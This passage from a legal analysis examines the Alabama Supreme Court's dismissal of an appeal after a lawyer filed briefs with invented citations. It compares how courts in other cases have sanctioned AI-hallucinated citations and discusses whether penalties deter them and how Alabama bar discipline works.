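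The justices disagreed mainly about whether to dismiss the appeal or affirm the circuit court's judgment. The grandchildren would have lost either way, and the refusal to accept new briefs probably mattered more to them.

### Dismissal and affirmance

A court that dismisses an appeal does not decide whether the lower court was right, so the appellant never gets an answer to the question on appeal. In this case, the question was whether the grandchildren had sued too late.

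But an affirmance doesn't always provide that answer either. Justice Cook first favored an affirmance based on the lack of real authority in Hall's briefs, not on whether the circuit court was right. For the grandchildren, that would have been nearly the same as a dismissal.

Justice Sellers would have affirmed the judgment because he found no error in it. He was the only justice who would have decided Laurie and Mark's case. He explained his vote in one sentence, without discussing the limitations statutes or the alleged concealment. He would have relied on the same briefs that the other justices considered worthless, and he did not propose letting Laurie and Mark file better ones first.

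### Two explanations for the dismissal

In the body of the opinion, McCool treated the dismissal as the result of the court having nothing to review, but in footnote 5 he called it a sanction for egregious facts. He added that any sanctions will depend on the facts of each case. His numbered list of the sanctions on Hall does not include the dismissal.

These explanations could lead to different results for other clients. If a court must dismiss whenever it has nothing to review, it doesn't matter whether the client was innocent or the lawyer apologized. If dismissal is a sanction, the court has a choice, and it ought to explain why it chose a sanction that falls on people who may have done nothing wrong. The footnote supports the second reading and makes the decision narrower. Justice Mendheim mentioned that the court already had several similar cases before it. Under that reading, a client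 in one of them could argue that the lawyer's misconduct was less serious than Hall's and that the appeal should go on.

The footnote does not identify which facts were decisive, but for Cook they were the new fabrications after the warning and the apology. He thought sanctions for invented cases should generally fall on the lawyer rather than the client, and that dismissal should be "one of the last tools used, not the first tool." In future cases without such egregious facts, he would use some or all of the court's other sanctions instead of dismissing the appeal.

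Cook's distinction between a first mistake and a repeated one makes sense for punishing a lawyer, since a warning makes the second mistake harder to excuse, but it is less convincing as a reason to punish the clients. Hall got that warning from Bruce's brief, and McCool doesn't say whether Hall told Laurie and Mark about it. If he didn't, they had no more control over the reply brief than over the opening one. Dismissal also added little to Hall's own punishment, because he had already asked to leave the case and the court could impose the other four sanctions on him whether it dismissed or affirmed.

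Mendheim had the most sympathy for the clients, yet he voted to dismiss. He wrote that they had entrusted Hall with an important matter and that Hall's work on the appeal did not benefit them. He also remarked that they would have done better representing themselves, which is doubtful. Laurie and Mark could have written an honest brief, but they would have had to follow the same rules on citing authority. Mendheim did not explain why clients should bear the result when their lawyer had served them so badly.

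### Whether a lawyer's acts bind the client

Sellers based his objection on the law of agency, which covers people who act for others. The client is the principal, who keeps ultimate control, and the lawyer is the agent, who may do only what the client has authorized. An agent who goes beyond that authority cannot bind the principal. Sellers could not imagine that Laurie and Mark had authorized, encouraged or consented to citing nonexistent cases, so he would not dismiss their appeal over Hall's conduct.

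He cited no authority for this argument, and it goes further than courts usually do. Clients hire a lawyer to write briefs and leave the choice of cases to the lawyer. They don't authorize missed deadlines or forgotten arguments either, but courts regularly hold them responsible for both. If a lawyer's mistake counted against a client only when the client had approved it, almost anyone who lost because of such a mistake could ask to start again. Under ordinary agency law, a principal can also be responsible for an agent who does an authorized job badly, as an employer can be for a delivery driver who causes a crash.

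The best-known American precedent on the question is *Link v. Wabash Railroad*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1962. William Link sued the railroad after his car collided with a train. Six years later, his lawyer called on the morning of a pretrial conference to say he was busy with another case and would not attend. The judge dismissed the lawsuit that afternoon. The justices upheld the dismissal by a vote of four to three. Justice Harlan wrote that Link had chosen his lawyer and could not "avoid the consequences of the acts or omissions of this freely selected agent."

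Harlan also pointed out that someone innocent would be harmed whichever way the court ruled. Reviving the lawsuit would have made the railroad suffer for the failings of Link's lawyer. In the Alabama case, Bruce was in the railroad's position. He had won in the circuit court and had no part in choosing Hall. If one side has to suffer for a lawyer's failings, it is reasonable that it be the side that hired him.

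Justice Black, dissenting in *Link*, thought it deeply unfair to punish a plaintiff who, as far as anyone knew, had trusted his lawyer to handle the case, as most clients do. Choosing a lawyer gives a client little control over what the lawyer files. A client without legal training could read a brief full of invented citations and not notice that they were fake, particularly if they looked as convincing as Hall's did.

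Courts have since recognized some exceptions. In *Maples v. Thomas* (2012), two volunteer lawyers for a prisoner on Alabama's death row left their law firm without telling him or the court, and he missed a deadline to appeal. The U.S. Supreme Court excused the missed deadline because the lawyers had abandoned him and were no longer acting as his agents, but it kept the general rule that a client must bear a lawyer's negligence. In *Community Dental Services v. Tani* (2002), a federal appeals court had gone further and allowed a client to escape a default judgment because his lawyer had been grossly negligent.

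Hall's clients fall between these cases. He filed both briefs, so he did not abandon them, but a brief made mostly of false authorities may have helped them no more than a missing one. Sellers could have made a stronger argument by calling Hall's work so bad that it amounted to no representation at all. That would have protected clients in extreme cases without excusing every client whose lawyer makes a mistake. *Link*, which McCool does not cite, did not require the Alabama court to dismiss. The justices in *Link* held only that a federal judge had been allowed to end a lawsuit.

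### The refusal of new briefs

McCool gave two reasons for refusing the supplemental briefs that Drinkard, the grandchildren's trial lawyer, had requested. The appellate rules make no provision for replacing a lawyer's poor brief, after the deadline, with one containing new arguments and authorities. New briefs would also give the grandchildren "a second bite at the apple," which would be unfair to Bruce and hinder the efficient running of the courts.

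The first reason is weaker than it sounds because Rule 2, which the court used to dismiss the appeal, also allows an appellate court to suspend most of the appellate rules in a particular case for good cause. The justices could therefore have accepted new briefs, so the question was whether they should have.

Fairness to Bruce is the better reason. He had already paid lawyers to answer one brief and was waiting for a decision in a lawsuit against him by his niece and nephew. The grandchildren had also read his whole argument, so they could have written a new brief around its weak points. And they had already missed a chance to fix the problem. Once Bruce's lawyers identified the false citations, Hall could have asked to correct his opening brief, or at least filed an honest reply. The request for new briefs came only after the court ordered Hall to explain himself.

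Allowing new briefs might also have favored these clients over the clients of other bad lawyers. A client whose lawyer cites no authority normally loses and does not get to try again. It would be odd to give a second chance only to clients whose lawyers cited invented authorities.

However, Drinkard's request for new briefs covered both parties, so Bruce could have answered any new argument. Hall had offered to reimburse Bruce for dealing with the false citations, and the court could have made him pay for the new briefs too. It could also have limited them to issues that the grandchildren had raised in the circuit court and in their opening brief. Bruce would still have faced more delay and uncertainty, which Hall's money could not undo. But neither side would have had to pay for Hall's misconduct, and the court would have had real arguments to decide. McCool didn't discuss any of these possibilities.

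The clients' interest in new briefs depends partly on how strong their case was. An accurate brief could have used the real sentences in *Kelly* and *Parker*, but would still have had to explain why the grandchildren did not sue after the refusals of 2017. Sellers's conclusion suggests that they would have lost anyway, although he reached it without seeing the brief Drinkard wanted to write. In a stronger appeal, refusing new briefs could make clients lose a case they should have won, which is a good reason not to treat the refusal as a general rule.

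### Suing the lawyer

Harlan said that clients in Link's position could sue their lawyer for malpractice. This remedy is appealing because it shifts the loss to the person who caused it without burdening the opposing party.

In a malpractice claim, Laurie and Mark could easily show that Hall's work was incompetent, given his admissions at the hearing. Proving that his mistakes harmed them would be harder. Alabama, like most states, generally requires a malpractice plaintiff to show that the original case would have ended better with a competent lawyer. Lawyers call this the case within a case.

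The grandchildren would first have to persuade a court that the Alabama Supreme Court would have reversed the summary judgment if it had received a proper brief. Because a reversal would only have sent the lawsuit back to the circuit court, they would then have to show that they would have won there, for example by proving that Bruce had unduly influenced Betty or that she had lacked the capacity to amend her trust. Finally, they would have to establish how much they would have received.

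If a good brief would have given the grandchildren a 30% chance of winning the appeal, the chance they lost had value. They would probably still recover nothing for it in a malpractice case, because they would have to show that they would more likely than not have won. Hall would argue that his own clients' appeal was hopeless, and he could point to Justice Sellers, who had looked at the record and found no error. Sellers's opinion would not bind the malpractice judge, but it would make the grandchildren's claim harder to prove.

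The dismissal may have helped the clients slightly, because the court did not decide whether the judgment was correct. If the whole court had examined the judgment and found it correct, they would have had almost no way to argue that a better brief would have changed the outcome. They can still argue this, but only by paying for another lawsuit.

### A murder appeal that started again

New Mexico's highest court treated a client differently in September 2026. Oscar Renee Sandoval, sentenced to life for murdering the mother of his children, was appealing his conviction. His lawyer, Stephen Aarons, gave ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting what he called "a bulletproof summary," according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*.

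The resulting brief misrepresented both the evidence and the law. Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the fullest account of the order in *State v. Sandoval*, lists four invented witnesses in the brief, two of them police officers. The brief also attributed false testimony to three other people and misrepresented two of the court's decisions. Aarons admitted that he had not checked it before filing. He had not told Sandoval about the errors or the show-cause proceedings.

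All five justices held Aarons in contempt. They ordered him to pay $5,000 to a fund that protects clients, referred him to the state's disciplinary board and barred him from appearing before them until any disciplinary proceedings end. They found that he had shown a lack of remorse and of concern for his client. Aarons told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake.

Sandoval kept his appeal. Bot Mutiny reports that the justices appointed the public defender's office to represent him, struck all the briefs, and ordered new ones. They expected to hear the case in their 2026–2027 term. The Jerusalem Post confirms that a public defender took over and that the appeal was still pending, but it does not mention new briefs. The order is nonprecedential.

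The main legal difference is that Sandoval's appeal was criminal. In *Evitts v. Lucey* (1985), a Kentucky court had dismissed a man's appeal against his drug conviction because his lawyer left out a required document. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a convicted person has a constitutional right to effective counsel on a first appeal that the law guarantees. It added that a state can enforce its procedural rules by punishing the lawyer instead of the client. If New Mexico had dismissed Sandoval's appeal over the invented testimony, he would have had a strong argument that it violated this right. People in ordinary civil lawsuits have no such right, so Laurie and Mark could not make that argument.

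The stakes also differ, because money can at least partly replace a lost inheritance, but a successful malpractice claim would not get Sandoval out of prison. New briefs cost the other side money in both cases, but in New Mexico the other side is the state, which can absorb the expense more easily than a private person.

Other courts have also tried to spare criminal defendants the consequences of lawyers' conduct. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *United States v. Farris* (2026), a federal appeals court removed a defendant's appointed lawyer and refused to pay him after he admitted using AI to draft the defendant's appellate brief. Bloomberg Government's *Georgia Prosecutor Punished for AI Errors in Murder Case Briefs* (2026) reports that a trial judge relied on a prosecutor's brief that cited nonexistent cases when denying a new trial to Hannah Payne, who had been convicted of murder.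 Georgia's Supreme Court threw out that ruling and sent the case back, but did not overturn the conviction.

Still, a civil court can punish a lawyer without ending the case. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi disqualified lawyers on both sides of a dispute over legal fees because of AI errors, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors*. Disqualification makes clients find and pay for new lawyers, but it does not by itself end their case.

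The boundary between civil and criminal cases can also be unclear, and the threat of dismissal is not limited to disputes about money. Habeas corpus, the procedure for challenging a person's detention, is technically civil even though the person's freedom is at stake. In *Dehghani v. Castro* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of New Mexico ordered a detained woman's lawyer to explain why it should not dismiss her habeas petition and why it should not sanction him over his brief.

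The right to effective counsel gave New Mexico good reason to let Sandoval start again, but it does not explain why Alabama had to refuse Laurie and Mark. The outcomes for the clients also did not match the justices' views of their lawyers. Hall appeared remorseful, but his clients still lost their appeal. The New Mexico justices thought Aarons showed no remorse, but they treated his lack of concern for Sandoval as part of the misconduct and gave Sandoval a new lawyer.

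## How courts punish invented citations, and whether it deters

In June 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. The lawyers had at first defended the cases as real. Other courts had cited the ruling at least 265 times by June 2026, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026).

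For the next two years, judges mostly imposed small fines. Anna Manasco, the federal judge in the Butler Snow case, surveyed these rulings in July 2025, and nearly all the penalties she listed were between $500 and $5,000. She concluded that these penalties were not working and imposed a much harsher one. Other judges in Alabama have since sanctioned several more lawyers, with very different results.

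### Alabama's federal courts

Manasco explained her penalty in *Johnson v. Dunn* in the *Sanctions Order* (2025) of the US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama. Frankie Johnson, a prisoner, was suing Jefferson Dunn, the former head of Alabama's prison system. Butler Snow, the firm representing Dunn, filed two discovery motions in May 2025. Matthew Reeves, a partner, had asked ChatGPT for cases supporting two simple points and had added five citations without checking them. William Cranford, who drafted and signed the motions, checked Reeves's additions only for typos and grammar. William Lunsford, who led the group, had his name on both motions but skimmed one and did not read the other. Johnson's lawyers noticed problems with the citations. For example, the only real *Kelley v. City of Birmingham* they could find was a 1939 traffic case.

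Manasco had trouble finding a rule that the lawyers had broken. Rule 11 of the federal civil rules, like Alabama's Rule 25A, makes lawyers vouch for the legal arguments in filings they sign, but Rule 11 exempts discovery motions. Alabama's conduct rule on false statements to a court covers only those made knowingly. She therefore relied on the court's inherent authority to sanction lawyers, which in federal court requires bad faith or something equivalent. She found that all three lawyers had been so indifferent to the truth of their filings that their conduct was "tantamount to bad faith." The Alabama Supreme Court made no such finding about Hall.

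She publicly reprimanded the three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the State Bar, but did not fine anyone. They also had to give copies of her order to every lawyer in their firm, and to the client, opposing lawyers and judge in each of their pending cases. She decided against suspending them from practice in the district, partly because the outside audit of their earlier filings had found no other invented citations. She did not sanction Butler Snow, which had warned its lawyers about AI in June 2023 and required written permission to use it for research.

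The firm asked for leniency because real cases supported the same points. Manasco refused, calling this support "a stroke of pure luck." She reasoned that leniency would tempt lawyers who are confident about the law to use AI without checking it. Hall could have made the same request for his invented quotations from *Kelly* and *Parker*, and her reasoning would apply equally to him.

The next case came from the federal court in Mobile, Hall's city. In *United States v. McGee*, a court-appointed defense lawyer asked to postpone a criminal trial in a motion that cited nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations. He had used Ghostwriter Legal. Ropes & Gray, a law firm that collects court orders on AI, reports that he knew ChatGPT could invent cases but believed this program was reliable. In October 2025 the judge fined him $5,000, asked a panel to consider removing him from the list of appointed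 lawyers, and required him to file the order in his active cases and in any new case for a year. His client no longer trusted him and asked for a new lawyer, although this would cause a considerable delay.

In November 2025 a bankruptcy judge reprimanded a lawyer representing a creditor of Jackson Hospital. Her filings kept misciting sources and reused an invented quotation after the hospital, its lender and the court had all pointed out serious problems with her authorities. She had "doubled down, tripled down, and quadrupled down," according to the opinion quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Bankruptcy Judge Reprimands Ex-Gordon Rees Lawyer for AI Citations* (2025). She had also denied that AI was involved. Her lawyer said she had not been fully truthful "out of fear." The judge revoked her permission to appear in the case as an out-of-state lawyer and sent the opinion to the bar authorities.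 He did not sanction her former firm, Gordon Rees, which had already repaid more than $55,000 in legal fees to the other side's lawyers.

The two most useful cases to compare came from the same judge, Harold Mooty, within two months. The US District Court for the Northern District of Alabama's *Sanctions Order Against Edward Eugene May, II* (2026) concerns the first, an insurance dispute called *State National v. Treadwell*. May had filed a short response containing two quotations that Mooty could not find in the cases May named, or anywhere else. May admitted passing his draft back and forth between ChatGPT and another program, OpenCase, and not checking every quotation. He filed his explanation 26 minutes late, misspelled "cause" in its title and arrived about ten minutes late for the hearing. Mooty criticized his "cavalier approach" but gave him credit for being open and apologetic. Mooty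 publicly reprimanded May and made him send the order to his clients, opposing lawyers and judges. He warned that a repeat could bring a fine, removal from the case, a bar referral and suspension.

In the second case, H. Gregory Harp represented a woman suing Regions Bank for employment discrimination. His brief attributed false quotations to four real cases. Yona reports in *Alabama Attorney Suspended for Filing False Quotes and Deleting ChatGPT Account* that Harp first told Mooty he had "no idea" how the quotations got there and had not used ChatGPT. He then admitted using a free version for proofreading. Mooty ordered him to hand over his chat history. Harp replied that it had been deleted, but screenshots he submitted showed that he had bought a paid subscription four days before filing the brief. He canceled it in April 2026, a week before it was due to end, and received a $5.27 refund.

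Mooty held Harp in civil contempt and found that he had destroyed evidence. He suspended Harp from practice in the district for six months, removed him from the case and referred him to the bar. Mooty had never imagined dealing with such "atrocious conduct," according to Varona (2026), in *Ala. Atty Suspended Over 'Atrocious' Bid To Cover Up AI Use*.

### Appeals courts and suspensions elsewhere

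Appeals courts have also differed. In *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California court found that 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were invented. It fined him $10,000 and notified the State Bar, but still decided his client's appeal on the merits and affirmed the judgment. It awarded the other side no legal fees because their lawyers had not noticed the false quotations. Hall's $17,200 went to Bruce partly because Bruce's lawyers had noticed Hall's invented citations.

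A New York appeal, *LeTennier*, resembles Hall's case more closely. The lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations, many of which he filed after learning of the problem. *Beyond the Mirage*, an article from the New York State Bar Association, reports that he told the judges 90% of his citations were accurate, which did not persuade them. They fined him $5,000 for the fake citations alone.

Two federal appeals courts sanctioned lawyers in early 2026. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, the Fifth Circuit ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500. The court wrote that she had "misled, evaded, and violated her duties" when it confronted her about false quotations (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). In *Whiting v. City of Athens*, the ruling whose stern language McCool quoted, the Sixth Circuit ordered two lawyers to pay $15,000 each, plus the other side's legal fees and double costs. The lawyers had disputed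 the court's order to explain their citations and had not answered its questions.

Georgia's Supreme Court imposed a heavier penalty in the murder case of Hannah Payne, barring the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months. The prosecutor had used AI to draft both the order that the trial judge signed and her briefs in the appeal. ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* reports that the justices listed nine problem cases and she then identified twelve more. She also withdrew nine authorities from her December 2025 brief. She admitted using AI after the justices asked for an explanation, but by then she had made the same kind of error in both the trial court and the Supreme Court.

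Ohio imposed the most severe penalty on November 24, 2026. A Cleveland lawyer had cited four nonexistent cases in a federal lawsuit against the city. When the judge asked for copies, she submitted 1,395 pages of other cases. At the hearing she offered three cases with similar names or different dates, and admitted using AI only when the judge asked her directly. In October 2025 he ordered her to pay $7,500. She agreed to pay $250 a month but had paid nothing by her disciplinary hearing in March 2026.

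The Supreme Court of Ohio then suspended her indefinitely. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) shows that the suspension was only partly about AI. The complaint covered five client matters, and most of the $647,000 she owed came from a malpractice judgment over a roofing dispute. The $7,500 is therefore a better measure of the punishment a court thought the four citations deserved.

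### What raises a penalty

The table lists penalties roughly from lightest to heaviest. It ranks a limit on a lawyer's right to appear in court as heavier than a fine, though some lawyers might rather be removed from one case than pay $15,000.

| Case | False material | What counted for or against the lawyer | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| *State National v. Treadwell* (2026) | 2 invented quotations | Admitted it, but was late and careless | Public reprimand |
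| *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026) | Invented quotations and assertions | Evasive | $2,500 |
| *Mata v. Avianca* (2023) | Nonexistent cases | First defended them as real | $5,000 |
| *LeTennier* (2026) | 23 fake citations | Added more after a warning | $5,000 for the false citations |
| *United States v. McGee* (2025) | Nonexistent cases and misattributed quotations | Admitted it; public money paid for his work | $5,000; possible removal from the appointment list |
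| *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) | 21 invented quotations in the opening brief, more in the reply | Nobody warned him before the reply | $10,000; notice to the bar |
| *Whiting v. City of Athens* (2026) | Nonexistent cases and false statements of fact | Did not answer the court's questions | $15,000 each, legal fees, double costs |
| *Ibach v. Stewart* (2026) | 14 nonexistent cases, 14 other sources with invented quotations | Added more after a warning; later admitted it, apologized and paid early | $17,200, double costs, co-signature requirement, bar referral |
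| *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025) | 5 false citations | Admitted it, but had ignored the firm's warnings or checked nothing | Reprimand, removal from the case, bar referral |
| Jackson Hospital bankruptcy (2025) | Misdescribed authorities and invented quotations | Repeated it after warnings and denied using AI | Reprimand, removal from the case, bar referral |
| *Payne v. State* (2026) | At least 21 false or misdescribed cases | Repeated it on appeal | Six-month suspension from one court |
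| Harp's case (2026) | 4 invented quotations | Denied it and deleted evidence | Contempt, six-month suspension from the district, removal, bar referral |
| Cleveland lawyer (2025 and 2026) | 4 nonexistent cases | Evasive; much other misconduct | $7,500, then indefinite suspension |

The number of false citations is a poor guide to how severe the punishment will be. Harp had four and lost his right to practice in the district for six months, while the New York lawyer had 23 and paid $5,000. A larger number can still raise the amount a lawyer has to reimburse the other side, because someone has to look up each citation.

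Repeating the errors after a warning seems to matter more. Lawyers did this in *LeTennier*, Hall's case and the Jackson Hospital bankruptcy, and two of those three courts restricted the lawyer's right to appear and also imposed or noted a payment. The Georgia prosecutor repeated her errors too, though ABA Journal's account does not show that anyone had warned her before she filed the appeal brief. *LeTennier* is a strong counterexample, because the lawyer did much of what Hall did but paid less than a third as much.

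The clearest evidence suggests that courts punish concealment more harshly. Mooty dealt with both May and Harp, who had each filed a few invented quotations attributed to real cases. May received a reprimand and Harp a six-month suspension. Harp's lies and the deleted account are much more likely to explain the difference than Harp's two extra quotations. Belanger (2025), in *You won’t believe the excuses lawyers have after getting busted*, reviewed 23 cases with sanctions and found that judges often said admitting AI use was the simplest way to get a lighter penalty.

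But candor does not guarantee a lighter penalty. The Butler Snow lawyers admitted the truth within days and were still removed from the case, while the lawyers in *Mata* and *Fletcher* resisted and paid a few thousand dollars. The penalty evidently depends a lot on the judge. The table also covers mostly prominent cases, so it can indicate which factors matter to judges but not how much each one adds to the penalty.

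Hall's payment looks large beside ordinary fines, though it was compensation. The database kept by Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the French business school HEC Paris, lists 15 American decisions about lawyers between April 23 and May 6, 2026, not counting the Georgia prosecutor. Charlotin records a sum of money for seven of them. Hall's was the highest, the next highest was $7,000, and the median was $2,500. Most of the others were fines. Gordon Rees repaid about three times as much as Hall without a court order.

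The Alabama Supreme Court's penalty was in the middle of the range for the lawyer, since he can still practice, but unusually harsh for the clients. Manasco let Dunn file corrected motions, and the California court decided *Noland* on its merits, while Laurie and Mark got neither a chance to correct their filings nor a decision on the merits.

### Manasco's case against fines

Manasco gave three reasons for going beyond a fine. If fines and embarrassment worked, she wrote, "there would not be so many cases to cite." She also thought a fine did not reflect how serious a breach of duty it is for a lawyer to invent legal authority, and that a fine has little effect when the client learns what happened and keeps the lawyer, as Alabama's attorney general did with Lunsford. In her view, a penalty should make this use of AI unprofitable.

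By a rough estimate, a lawyer who cared only about fines would save money by not checking citations. At the lowest error rate that Liu and colleagues measured, an unchecked brief with 30 citations has a 31% chance of containing a false one. Checking all 30 at ten minutes each would take five hours, worth $1,500 at $300 an hour. If courts caught and fined half of the lawyers who filed briefs with false citations, a $5,000 fine would cost an average of $775 per unchecked brief.

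Few lawyers are likely to think this way. Those who bill by the hour are paid for checking, and even a small sanction can cause trouble later. In 2025 a federal judge in Wyoming fined lawyers between $1,000 and $3,000 over citations to eight nonexistent cases. The following year a Massachusetts judge cited that episode when he refused to let one of those lawyers appear in a lawsuit there, as Calvert reports.

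A larger problem is that many of these lawyers apparently never weighed the risk. The lawyer in *McGee* thought he had found a program that did not invent cases. Reeves had good research databases at his firm and knew he was breaking its written policy, but he was looking for support for two routine points. Heavier penalties deter people who expect to be caught, but they do much less to deter someone who believes the citations are real, except by making the danger better known.

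Publicity alone has not stopped lawyers from citing invented cases. Willison (2025), a programmer who wrote about *Mata* when it was news, had hoped the story would "inoculate" lawyers against making the same mistake, but two years later he called that hope naive. The lawyers most at risk may also be hard to reach. In a sample of 114 cases, Stanford CIS, a Stanford research center on law and technology, found that the lawyers were overwhelmingly from solo or small firms, where there may be no AI policy and no colleague to check a draft.

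Severe penalties could even make matters worse if they encourage lawyers to lie. The lawyer in the Jackson Hospital case said through her lawyer that she had lied out of fear. Mooty's two orders deal with this risk sensibly, because together they give a lawyer who has made a mistake a strong reason to admit it. If every invented quotation led to suspension, Harp would have had less to lose by deleting his account.

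New cases don't prove that either fines or disqualification failed, because nobody knows how many lawyers read about *Mata* or *Johnson* and then checked their citations. Manasco's first argument, that more cases show fines failed, would also count against disqualification, her own approach. May and Harp both filed their invented quotations in her district, months after she had disqualified three lawyers there and ordered the clerk to submit her opinion for publication. In April 2026 the same court admonished another lawyer over a false quotation, in a lawsuit against the Alabama Department of Corrections.

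### What the case counts can and cannot settle

Charlotin's database is the usual evidence that the problem is growing. It had 116 cases in May 2025, when Willison wrote about it, and about 712 by the end of that year (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025). By November 23, 2026, it had 2,334 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026).

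The number of new cases each quarter is more informative than the running total, which can only rise, and it has started to fall. Robert gives 462 new cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline. He also told Robert that he did not think there were "that many cases, all things considered."

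Neither the earlier rise nor the recent fall shows what penalties have achieved. The first reason is that lawyers use AI much more than they did. In a survey cited by Hicks, 96% of law students in summer jobs at firms said they used it at work, up from 80% a year before. If the number of briefs written with AI doubled while the share with false citations fell by 40%, there would still be 20% more briefs with false citations, even though the average lawyer had become much more careful.

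Detection also changes. If courts had been catching half of those briefs and now caught three-quarters, the number of known cases would rise by 80%. Judges and opposing lawyers now know what to look for, and they have software that can quickly find a nonexistent case. UNC Law Library notes that the only visible cases are those in which someone caught the error and a court reported it. Such errors are easy to miss. In *Noland*, the opposing lawyers missed nearly two dozen invented quotations, and only the court's own check exposed them.

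The fall could also be partly an illusion. The Fifth Circuit observed in February that the problem now often involves false quotations or statements attributed to real cases, which are harder to spot than nonexistent cases. If lawyers now check only that a case exists, the count would fall even though many errors remained.

Invented citations also take time to appear in the counts. Harp filed his brief in November 2025, and Mooty sanctioned him the following May. Charlotin adds older decisions to his database as he finds them. If Robert's quarterly figures cover the whole database, about 944 of its cases date from before 2026, a third more than the 712 it held at the end of December. A similar increase would raise the third quarter of 2026 from 376 cases to about 500, more than in the first quarter. In Britain, the count was still rising in the autumn. Lee (2026), in *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False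 Citations*, counted confirmed and suspected cases up to September 3, and Lee's count reached 100 on October 28.

Charlotin's explanation for the fall is plausible but unproven. The newest model that Liu and colleagues tested was not the most accurate, though later models and tools with search may be more accurate.

Counts of these cases vary by source. In early June 2026, Charlotin had listed 1,058 American cases, while Lexis had marked 889 decisions and Westlaw 797, according to UNC Law Library. Charlotin includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, which he describes as a judgment call. Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) used 719 of his entries and cautioned that he had not fully documented how he collected them. Entries can also be very inaccurate. The one for *Ibach v. Stewart* lists five fabricated cases and three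 false quotations, far fewer than McCool found.

Most of the people in the database are not lawyers. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) lists 668 American cases in the database from 2026, up to July 27. People representing themselves accounted for 405 of them and lawyers for 256. Self-represented people are unlikely to follow news about sanctioned lawyers, and courts rarely fine them. Charlotin's entries for April 23 to May 6 include 24 such Americans, none of whom had to pay anything. The number of cases could therefore rise even if every American lawyer stopped making this mistake.

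In Langham's data, courts imposed monetary sanctions in 97 of the 524 American cases from 2025 (19%) and in 58 of the 668 from 2026 (9%). Referrals for discipline fell from 11% to 3%. Both declines count against her view that judges have lost patience, although delay must explain part of the drop, since judges had not finished with many of the newer cases. Still, there is little sign that Manasco's approach has become the norm. The most common fine remained between $1,000 and $5,000, so courts nationwide have hardly tried the harsher penalties she wanted.

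A better test would take random samples of lawyers' filings from several courts, before and after a well-known sanction, and check every citation, whether or not anyone had complained about the filing. If false citations fell faster in the Northern District of Alabama after July 2025 than in similar districts that imposed only small fines, that would be evidence for Manasco's position. The Butler Snow audit was a small version of this test, but it had no comparison group.

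## Bar discipline and rules on lawyers' use of AI

Of Hall's four sanctions, only the referral to the Alabama State Bar could lead to the loss of his law license. The referral did not itself impose any discipline, and the Bar did not need it to start an investigation, because Hall had already reported himself. Under the Alabama Judicial System's *Alabama Rules of Disciplinary Procedure, Rule 3*, the Bar's general counsel can open an investigation based on information from any source.

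The Alabama Supreme Court has final authority over the legal profession, and the Bar's disciplinary lawyers investigate and prosecute on its behalf, according to the Alabama State Bar's *Lawyer Regulation*. These lawyers do not investigate malpractice claims, so Laurie and Mark would still have to sue Hall to establish that his work caused them to lose their appeal.

### From a complaint to a penalty

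*Alabama Rules of Disciplinary Procedure, Rule 12* lays out the usual steps:

1. The Bar's general counsel, Roman Shaul, or a local grievance committee investigates. Without holding a formal hearing, the investigator recommends dismissal, a private or public reprimand, or formal charges.
2. The Disciplinary Commission chooses among the same options by majority vote. Under *Alabama Rules of Disciplinary Procedure, Rule 5*, it consists of six Bar members whom the Bar's governing board appoints.
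3. If the Commission decides on a reprimand, the lawyer has 14 days to accept it, ask the Commission to reconsider, or demand formal charges.
4. Formal charges go to a Disciplinary Board for a hearing, where the lawyer can bring counsel, present evidence and question witnesses.
5. Either side can appeal an adverse Board decision to the Alabama Supreme Court within 14 days.

The last step makes Justice Sellers's worry about the court's future impartiality more concrete. If Hall contested his discipline, his appeal would go to the justices who had called his conduct egregious. They would also learn of a decision in his favor, because the Bar must notify the court within 14 days if the Commission dismisses a complaint, and Shaul can appeal the dismissal.

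The possible penalties are in *Ala. R. Disc. P. 8*, and *Alabama Rules of Disciplinary Procedure, Rule 33* covers how the Bar announces them.

| Penalty | Effect on the lawyer's practice | Publicity |
|---|---|---|
| Private reprimand | None | Not public |
| Public reprimand | None | The Bar's official publication, and in the stricter version also its website and local newspapers |
| Probation | The lawyer practices under set conditions for a fixed period | Normally public |
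| Suspension | No practice, usually for 45 days to five years | Bar publication, website and local newspapers |
| Disbarment | No practice, and no application for reinstatement for at least five years | Bar publication, website and local newspapers |

The Bar can add other measures, including classes, a new ethics exam, restitution and limits on practice. It could, for example, impose a co-signature requirement like the court's on Hall's work in other courts.

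### No published result for Hall by May

The Bar's commissioners met on May 1, a week after the ruling, with Justices Sellers and Cook as guests. Shaul told the commissioners about the case, according to the Alabama State Bar's *Board of Bar Commission Minutes* (2026). The minutes call the penalty a $17,000 fine, although it was $17,200 and went to Bruce as compensation. They list public reprimands for two other lawyers but no discipline for Hall. It is unclear whether the Bar has acted since.

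Rule 30 of the *Alabama Rules of Disciplinary Procedure* keeps most proceedings confidential until the lawyer pleads guilty, which includes accepting a reprimand, or until the Commission or a Board finds the lawyer guilty. Even then, the Commission can vote to keep a case confidential if publicity would do the lawyer far more harm than the offense warrants. The lack of news about Hall's case could therefore mean that the Bar is still investigating him, has dismissed the complaint, or has reprimanded him privately.

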